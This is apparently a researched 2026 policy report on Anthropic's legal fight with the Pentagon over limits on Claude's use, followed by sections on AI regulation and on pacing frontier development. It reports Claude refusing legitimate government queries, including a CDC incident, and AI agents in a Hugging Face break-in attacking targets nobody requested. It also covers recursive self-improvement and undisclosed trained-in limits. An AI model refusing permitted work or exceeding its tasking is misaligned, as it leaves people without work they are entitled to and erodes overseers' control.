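American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of the relationship is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August. It rests mostly on undisputed facts. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements of the same size that summer.

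From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Its terms of use were looser than those for the public. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. The contract set these limits, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

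In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Under such a clause, only the law and the military's own rules would limit how Claude was used. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand applied to other suppliers too.

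Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, it argued that existing law "was not written to address" a model's ability to read millions of people's records, which officials could never do one by one. On weapons, it said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for uses where a mistake could kill people. Better models could resolve the objection about weapons, but they make the one about surveillance stronger.

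The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore more about who had the final say on how Claude could be used than about any planned operation.

### The emails and the deadline

Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, from December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* that their emails became public on 30 June. The two men exchanged draft contract language and argued about specific uses. Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowing how the models behaved and were "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

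That offer weakens President Trump's later charge that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military. But the company would not drop the two limits, and told the court that doing so would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had set it up.

An argument over the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by American forces on 3 January made things worse. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in the capture. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael's conclusion that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

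On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products endanger national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what the country needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile treating Claude as too dangerous to use with forcing Anthropic to supply it because the country needs it.

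Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter affected customers only where they used Claude "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts. Two days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

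### What the other labs and their employees did

In the days around the deadline, several hundred Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their employers to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused, and argued that the Pentagon was trying to play the companies off against each other. In March, OpenAI and Google employees also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

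xAI had accepted "all lawful uses" on classified systems before the deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. Altman said the agreement respected limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons much like Anthropic's, but the contract allowed all lawful purposes and relied largely on existing law and Pentagon policy to prohibit those uses. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans. By May the Pentagon also had agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX for its classified networks.

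OpenAI's agreement suggests that a lab could get some written assurances if it accepted the Pentagon's clause first. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law changed or government lawyers interpreted it in the government's favor. The difference would matter only if the government tried to do something lawful, or arguably lawful, that Anthropic considered unacceptable.

### Two laws and two courts

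Hegseth based the designation on two statutes. One of them, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert sensitive systems the military buys. Challenges under that section don't have to go to a special court, so Anthropic could sue in the federal trial court in San Francisco, where the company is based. Anthropic also challenged Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors in that case.

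Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies to civilian agencies too. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt it or deny its use. Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review decisions under this section. A company has 60 days from the notice to ask for a review (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

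| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the designation | 8 April: judges refuse to pause it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin strikes it down | 25 September: judges uphold it, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

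### The early rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended the section 3252 designation and the wider bans until the court decides the case. She thought Anthropic would probably show that the government had punished it for publicly criticising the Pentagon. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. It reportedly obeyed the order in the meantime.

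The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But in a passage that MeriTalk quotes, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict". The United States was then at war with Iran.

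Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called this "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* objected that the judges had not endorsed what Hegseth did. They had declined to step in early and agreed to hear the case quickly. At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges seemed to favour the government. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

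### Lin's judgment of 27 August

Lin struck down the section 3252 designation after reading the government's evidence, which she found "slim". Its entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. By August the government had retreated from that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

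The government's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was distrust, which it attributed to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its criticism of the Pentagon's views on AI. Lin treated this as close to an admission that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids.

She also compared the alleged danger with officials' conduct. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed declaring Claude essential to national security. Immediately after it, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract and wrote "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing sensitive uses of Mythos. Lin concluded that officials did not really fear sabotage and had wanted to make a public example of the company.

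Lin's other findings would have defeated the designation even without her ruling on speech. She found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. The government had given the company no chance to respond beforehand and admitted making procedural errors. Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic in unrelated business. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. Gellis and Masnick report in *supply chain risk* that she made the injunction permanent and set the designation aside.

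### The D.C. Circuit's decision of 25 September

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. Trump had appointed both of them. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas reasons roughly as follows:

1. The statute covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function.
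2. In ordinary usage, to manipulate something is to control it skilfully, and to deny something is to refuse it. Neither word requires a bad motive.
3. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals have stopped government users more than once.
4. Anthropic's conduct therefore creates the risk that the statute describes, however good its intentions.

Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic replied that it could not reach into a deployed copy of Claude. Katsas accepted that the company had no remote switch, but pointed out that it shapes the model's behaviour again with each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions "trapped in amber".

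One of the refusals was probably a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Lin had examined the same incident and found it harmless. The agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which blocked some of its questions, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. As far as her account shows, nothing similar had happened with Claude Gov. The incident shows that Claude can refuse a legitimate official, but it is weak evidence of how the military version behaves.

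The majority held that any failure to warn Anthropic in advance had done no harm, because the company later received the evidence, contested it and lost. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

This is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding of retaliation. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of section 3252, whose definition is narrower, but that does not explain why the two courts saw the government's motive so differently. They may have differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. A refusal to accept a contract term can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not easily why Hegseth told contractors to end all their business with Anthropic, or why Trump banned Claude from agencies that had no part in the dispute.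 The D.C. Circuit also deferred more to officials' judgments on national security.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, concluded that Anthropic fell outside the definition in section 4713. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, mistakenly reports the opposite.) She disagreed with the majority mainly about the word "manipulate".

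Courts often interpret an unclear word by the words around it. In section 4713, "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Henderson thought everything on the list described "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", a phrase quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). She found the same purpose in the law's history, which concerned "nefarious actors". Anthropic had deceived nobody, since it wrote its limits into a contract and the Pentagon knew about them when it signed.

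She also wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon disliked would present "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and becoming a national security threat.

The majority reasonably points out that the text attaches "maliciously" to only one item on the list, and that Congress could have attached it to the others. Henderson's reading still seems better, because software companies routinely limit what customers may do with their products, and Congress is unlikely to have meant that an openly agreed limit could put a supplier in the same category as a foreign spy. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind count against the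 majority's dictionary definitions. CCIA, a technology trade association, shares the concern about contractors, but it had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### How strong the Pentagon's case is

The Pentagon's underlying concern is serious, however the courts rule on the designation. A commander cannot stop mid-operation to ask a supplier whether the contract allows a particular use. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are imprecise, and the disagreement over the Maduro operation suggested that Anthropic might interpret its terms differently from the people relying on Claude. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down unexpectedly and causing an operation to fail.

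There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove a government that misuses AI, and courts can restrain it, but neither has much influence over Anthropic's terms of use. This objection also comes from outside the administration. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls such terms "reverse regulation", in which private firms set rules for public institutions, and urges caution when the rules concern basic questions of privacy and national security. Anthropic's complaint that surveillance law is out of date is an argument for Congress to change the law. But until it does, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few practical limits.

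The hidden limits in Fable 5 somewhat strengthened the case of Anthropic's critics in June. The limits applied to a public product and came three months after the designation, but a military buyer could reasonably ask whether Anthropic would always disclose what it had trained a model to hold back.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to designate Anthropic a security risk, since the Pentagon could have ended the contract and accepted Amodei's offer to help it switch. The majority answered that contractors also use Claude in work for the Pentagon, where it could fail just as badly, and that checking each use would have been slow and uncertain. That argument justifies keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's own projects, but not the order about unrelated business that Lin struck down.

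The government later took a narrower approach. In June a presidential memorandum required suppliers to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. It addresses the fear of a sudden shutdown, but not the refusals that a company trains into a model before delivery.

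Open weights would address that fear more directly, and the July letter's argument about customer control applies especially to the military. Anthropic partly made the same point in court when it argued that it had little control over Claude Gov after delivery, but in June it defended Fable 5 by pointing to how much control it kept. Both accounts can be true, because Claude Gov reached the Pentagon through partners' systems without the monitoring and blocking that Anthropic applies to its public models. But they mean that Anthropic was already supplying a customer it trusted more than the public with a capable model whose use it could not supervise.

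### Where the dispute stood in early December

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. The company also argued that the Pentagon had not given the advance notice Congress required, and that the majority's decision conflicted with earlier rulings and Lin's.

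Full courts rarely grant such requests. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) still expected this one to succeed because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition still appeared undecided when Morse wrote on 20 November. Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's judgment, but it is unclear from public reports whether it has. For now, civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it in work unrelated to the Pentagon. The section 4713 designation bars it from the Pentagon's own systems and the contracts that serve them.

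The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of that month. The 180-day deadline set in March had passed on 2 September, so replacing Claude probably took longer than planned. If Anthropic wins the rehearing, it will be able to compete for Pentagon work again, but the courts cannot require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

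Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before its stock market listing, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the figure, and Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly over the same months. Even so, the company gave up a $200 million agreement and risked much more to keep two restrictions on uses that the Pentagon said it had no plans for.

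## Regulation, testing and slowing AI development

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over how the government could use Claude, it was also asking for more government supervision of how it and its competitors develop AI. It was much less alone in this than in the Pentagon dispute, as other labs made similar proposals, and by the end of the year OpenAI was calling for a limit on what AI systems can do.

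### State laws and preemption

Anthropic backed three state laws on advanced AI: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 in early 2026. All three are mainly about disclosure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the approach as making developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. California's law puts its main duties on companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves out startups.

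Amodei had been less supportive of a stronger California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. He worried that rules written before the dangers were clear would create pointless work and miss the real risks. He writes that Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary safety policy.

Disclosure laws also need enforcement. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought SpaceXAI might have broken SB 53 by releasing Grok 4.5 without the required transparency report.

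Companies and lawmakers disagree about whether a federal law should override, or preempt, state laws. Anthropic argued in its June framework that Congress should not preempt state laws unless it passes a law at least as strong. Even then, Anthropic said, complying with the federal rules should not protect a company from liability under state law. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's framework, published eight days before Anthropic's, covered preemption in far more detail than the tests and assessors its system would depend on. Under OpenAI's plan, states could therefore lose their powers before a working federal system replaced them.

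### A regulator modelled on aviation

By June, Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough, mainly because of what Mythos Preview could do to computer systems. He proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them.

Anthropic's framework covers four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The largest developers would have to publish a safety plan and certify every year that they were following it. They would issue a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about critical incidents within 15 days. They would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and regularly test their own defences.

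An independent evaluator would see the unredacted reports, question the company and test its most capable models, then publish a verdict. Anthropic admits that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist. It also worries about "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient assessor, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Under the option that stops the agency from acting on its own view of a model's risk, a weak evaluator would leave the agency with little to act on.

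The FAA comparison fits Amodei's essay better than it fits the framework. In the essay, he wants the government to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Under the framework, an evaluator reviews the company's latest risk report but need not approve each model before release. The agency steps in after it finds a violation, so a dangerous model could be on sale for some time before then.

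In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared other lab leaders' proposals for a regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a body like FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal oversight. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling a model. Altman proposed an American-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted the rules to cover only the few most powerful models. They differed mostly over how much power to give a national government, and Amodei wanted to give it the most.

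Anthropic has also put money into the politics of regulation, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. An opposing political committee, Leading the Future, wants lighter rules and a single national standard. It has more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In his June essay, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the testing proposal and for a separate plan on job losses, without naming a sum. Those he thanked for comments on the essay include Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead Public First Action.

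### The executive order of 2 June

The Trump administration had taken a smaller step a week before, when Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, although it had already invited top AI executives to the signing.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to set up a testing system. They were to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at hacking, and the director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could ask whether an unfinished model met that standard. They could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners,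 and work with officials to choose those partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

| | Executive order, 2 June | Anthropic's framework, 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Hacking | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research |
| Who takes part | Developers that volunteer | All developers above the size thresholds |
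| Who assesses the model | The government, in secret | The developer and an independent evaluator, who publish their findings |
| If the model is too dangerous | No new power to stop it | Fines, a ban on further releases, limits on access |

Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental move towards a greater role for government. The order was fairly modest, since a company could ignore the whole process.

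The order states that nothing in its section on testing authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick required a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His requirement was legally compatible with the order because the sentence limits only what that section authorises, and he relied on export-control law. But a company that had read the sentence as a promise not to license models would have felt misled. The unpublished framework that the White House showed companies on 4 August set out the order's voluntary system.

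### The option to slow down

On 4 June, between the executive order and Amodei's essay, Anthropic published the post *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark. It argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

Much of its evidence comes from inside Anthropic. By May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In one test, Mythos Preview sped up the code that trains a small model 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to speed it up fourfold.

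The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic asked Claude what to do next at 129 points where its researchers had gone down a wrong path. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At a separate set of points where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the suggestions. These results show that the assistant greatly speeds up research, but not that it could run the research by itself. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported a sceptical reception.

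Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and that it lacks the means to do so. Fortune (2026) overstated this when it described their post as urging an industry-wide pause. Several leading labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and prove to each other that they had. They would need to agree in advance what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking compliance would be harder than in nuclear arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

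The post imposed no requirements on anyone, but Anthropic promised to research verification and bring people together to discuss it. The company said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that if it stopped alone, another company would take the lead.

AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a test of Anthropic's sincerity in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 10 June. He argued that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic had done the reverse with Fable 5, whose limits on AI development work applied to customers but not to its own staff. Howard was wrong that his rule would stop the frontier from advancing, since a rival could use the model to build a better one. He didn't want a slowdown himself. But his criticism of Anthropic is a good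 one, because the company was warning about AI that speeds up AI research while keeping its best tool for that research to itself.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Seven weeks later, on 28 July, employees across the industry made a similar request in the three-paragraph "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They do not specify the tools or ask anyone to slow down yet.

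SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. The letter had 1,224 signatories a day later and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it.

Anthropic's staff were the largest group of signatories. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening, which found 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. By LinkedIn's figures, that was nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. A much larger share of the companies' senior researchers signed.

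OpenAI's signatories included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Dean Ball, who now ran a group at OpenAI called Strategic Futures, also signed. In June he had wondered whether the order against Fable 5 was "lawfare". Anthropic's signatories included Amodei, Clark and another co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Both companies endorsed the letter, but OpenAI was more cautious, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which owns the former xAI, was conspicuously missing.

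The timing helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed its models' part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". People who disagreed about what should happen next were able to sign the letter because it was vague, like the open-weights letter four days earlier. One signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, pointed out that labs that coordinated a slowdown without government approval might be breaking competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict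 what they produce.

### From an option to a speed limit

Amodei had previously wanted only the option to slow AI development, but by September he was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer and that, during the break-in at Hugging Face, a group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could infect computers across the whole internet.

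His plan had three parts. Each lab would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have, including to the training process. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent they could verify it. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

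In a letter on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws, apparently the ones Anthropic had backed, called on the companies to coordinate the pace of AI development. They wrote that this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay.

In November Amodei proposed putting these ideas into federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. "Speed limits" would keep AI from taking over its own development entirely, and the whole industry would have to pace the frontier. Amodei also mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that favoured steps like embedded evaluators for the whole industry.

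The same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This seems to conflict with the June post, which said the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world. The two positions can be reconciled if Amodei means that labs should slow down without stopping, and one reason he gives for not stopping is the danger of authoritarian states getting ahead. But over five months Anthropic had become keener on slowing down and less keen on pausing, and the boundary between the two is not obvious.

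### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

An agreement to go slower needs some measure of speed. On 22 November Pachocki proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The calculation is:

loss = the average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

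perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

A model that always predicted the next token correctly and with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts OpenAI's loss on its own private code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If the losses use natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the older model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. The drop looks small partly because the loss covers every token, including the many easy ones that both models get right.

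On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman set out how labs might use such a measure. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

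Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He thanked Pachocki for the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and wrote that he was "eager to collaborate" on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He argued that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, and that a cap on pretraining alone would push labs to do more reinforcement learning.

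His best example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. The difference came from training done after pretraining, the stage that loss measures. A lab that reached an agreed limit could therefore stop pretraining and keep making its model more capable by other means. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path".

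The labs' figures are also not comparable, because each lab measures loss on its own code. A company with tidy, repetitive software would get a lower loss than one with messier code, even if their models were equally good. A shared test would fix that, but the labs would have to keep its text out of their training data.

Kaplan's objections count against using perplexity alone, but he acknowledges that Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Loss also has an advantage over computing power, which Anthropic's June framework uses to decide which developers to cover. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who points out that much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. Loss would register that progress, which a threshold based on computing power would miss.

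The more important difference may be over verification. According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay includes outside verification, while Kaplan suggests evaluators inside the labs, as Anthropic already has. Without such evaluators, each company would report its own results on its own tests. Pachocki was still pressing for a limit in an interview published on 7 December, saying "We must establish a stopping point".

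### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that burden its competitors. In August Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are known for long queues. Amodei replied on X that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down, Fortune (2026) reports. His reply describes his critics' outlook but does not address the details of his own proposals, which are better evidence of whether the rules would burden competitors.

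Some of those details do favour Anthropic. The framework gives credit for safeguards that only a closed developer can maintain. It would also create official channels for reporting distillation to the government and to other large developers, which would help protect both national security and Anthropic's product, at public expense. The big labs already have the lawyers and security teams that compliance would require, as Axios observed, while a company that had just grown past the thresholds would have to build them quickly.

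A slowdown could help Anthropic even more, because companies that slow down together tend to keep their relative positions. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed pacing the race. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. But Karpf reaches the opposite conclusion from Sacks. He thinks Amodei is right about the danger of a commercial race and wants the government to have more power over the labs, because bank supervisors are effective only when backed by serious penalties. An evaluator working inside Anthropic by invitation cannot impose such penalties.

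Other parts of the framework are hard to explain as capture. The size thresholds spare nearly all startups and put the heaviest duties on Anthropic and its richest rivals, which can afford to comply as easily as Anthropic can. Anthropic also asked Congress not to let federal approval protect companies from state laws and lawsuits, a protection that a company using regulation as a shield would want. And it wants evaluators to be free to publish their disagreements with a company's account of its own risks, which could embarrass Anthropic in front of investors.

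The charge therefore doesn't explain well why Anthropic wants regulation at all, but it is a fairly strong objection to particular provisions. Without weakening the safety tests, Congress could base the thresholds on ability alone, leave distillation to ordinary commercial law and pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic itself suggests.

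## What explains Anthropic's isolation across the disputes

In late July Axios described Anthropic as "growing isolated across nearly every major policy fight". Other companies left the public fighting to Anthropic, but many agreed with it on the substance. Among the leading labs, Anthropic was alone in refusing the Pentagon's terms and in declining to sign the July letter. In its other disputes it had allies, including some of the officials it was fighting on other issues.

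| Dispute | What Anthropic wanted | Who stood with it | What its stance cost or earned | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Two limits on how the Pentagon uses Claude | Employees of rival labs, a trade association | Lost a $200 million agreement and, it says, billions in other business; gained standing with engineers | One designation struck down, the other upheld; rehearing request apparently pending |
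| The June order | An end to the controls | Nearly 150 security professionals | Nearly three weeks without its best models | Controls lifted, but Commerce can reimpose them |
| Open weights | Tests for capable models, no general ban | OpenAI, until it signed the letter | A weekend of criticism, no known loss of sales | No restrictions on open weights |
| Chips and distillation | Tighter chip controls, penalties for covert copying | The White House on distillation, House committee chairmen | Accusations of hypocrisy over pirated books | A new chip rule and an advisory, no sanctions |
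| Regulation | Mandatory testing and power to block releases | OpenAI on state laws; Google DeepMind's chief on testing, in a milder form | Accusations of regulatory capture | Federal testing still voluntary |
| Pacing AI development | Agreed limits on the rate of progress | OpenAI, over 1,200 lab employees, Elon Musk | Little so far | Proposals, no agreement |

### Rivals that agreed

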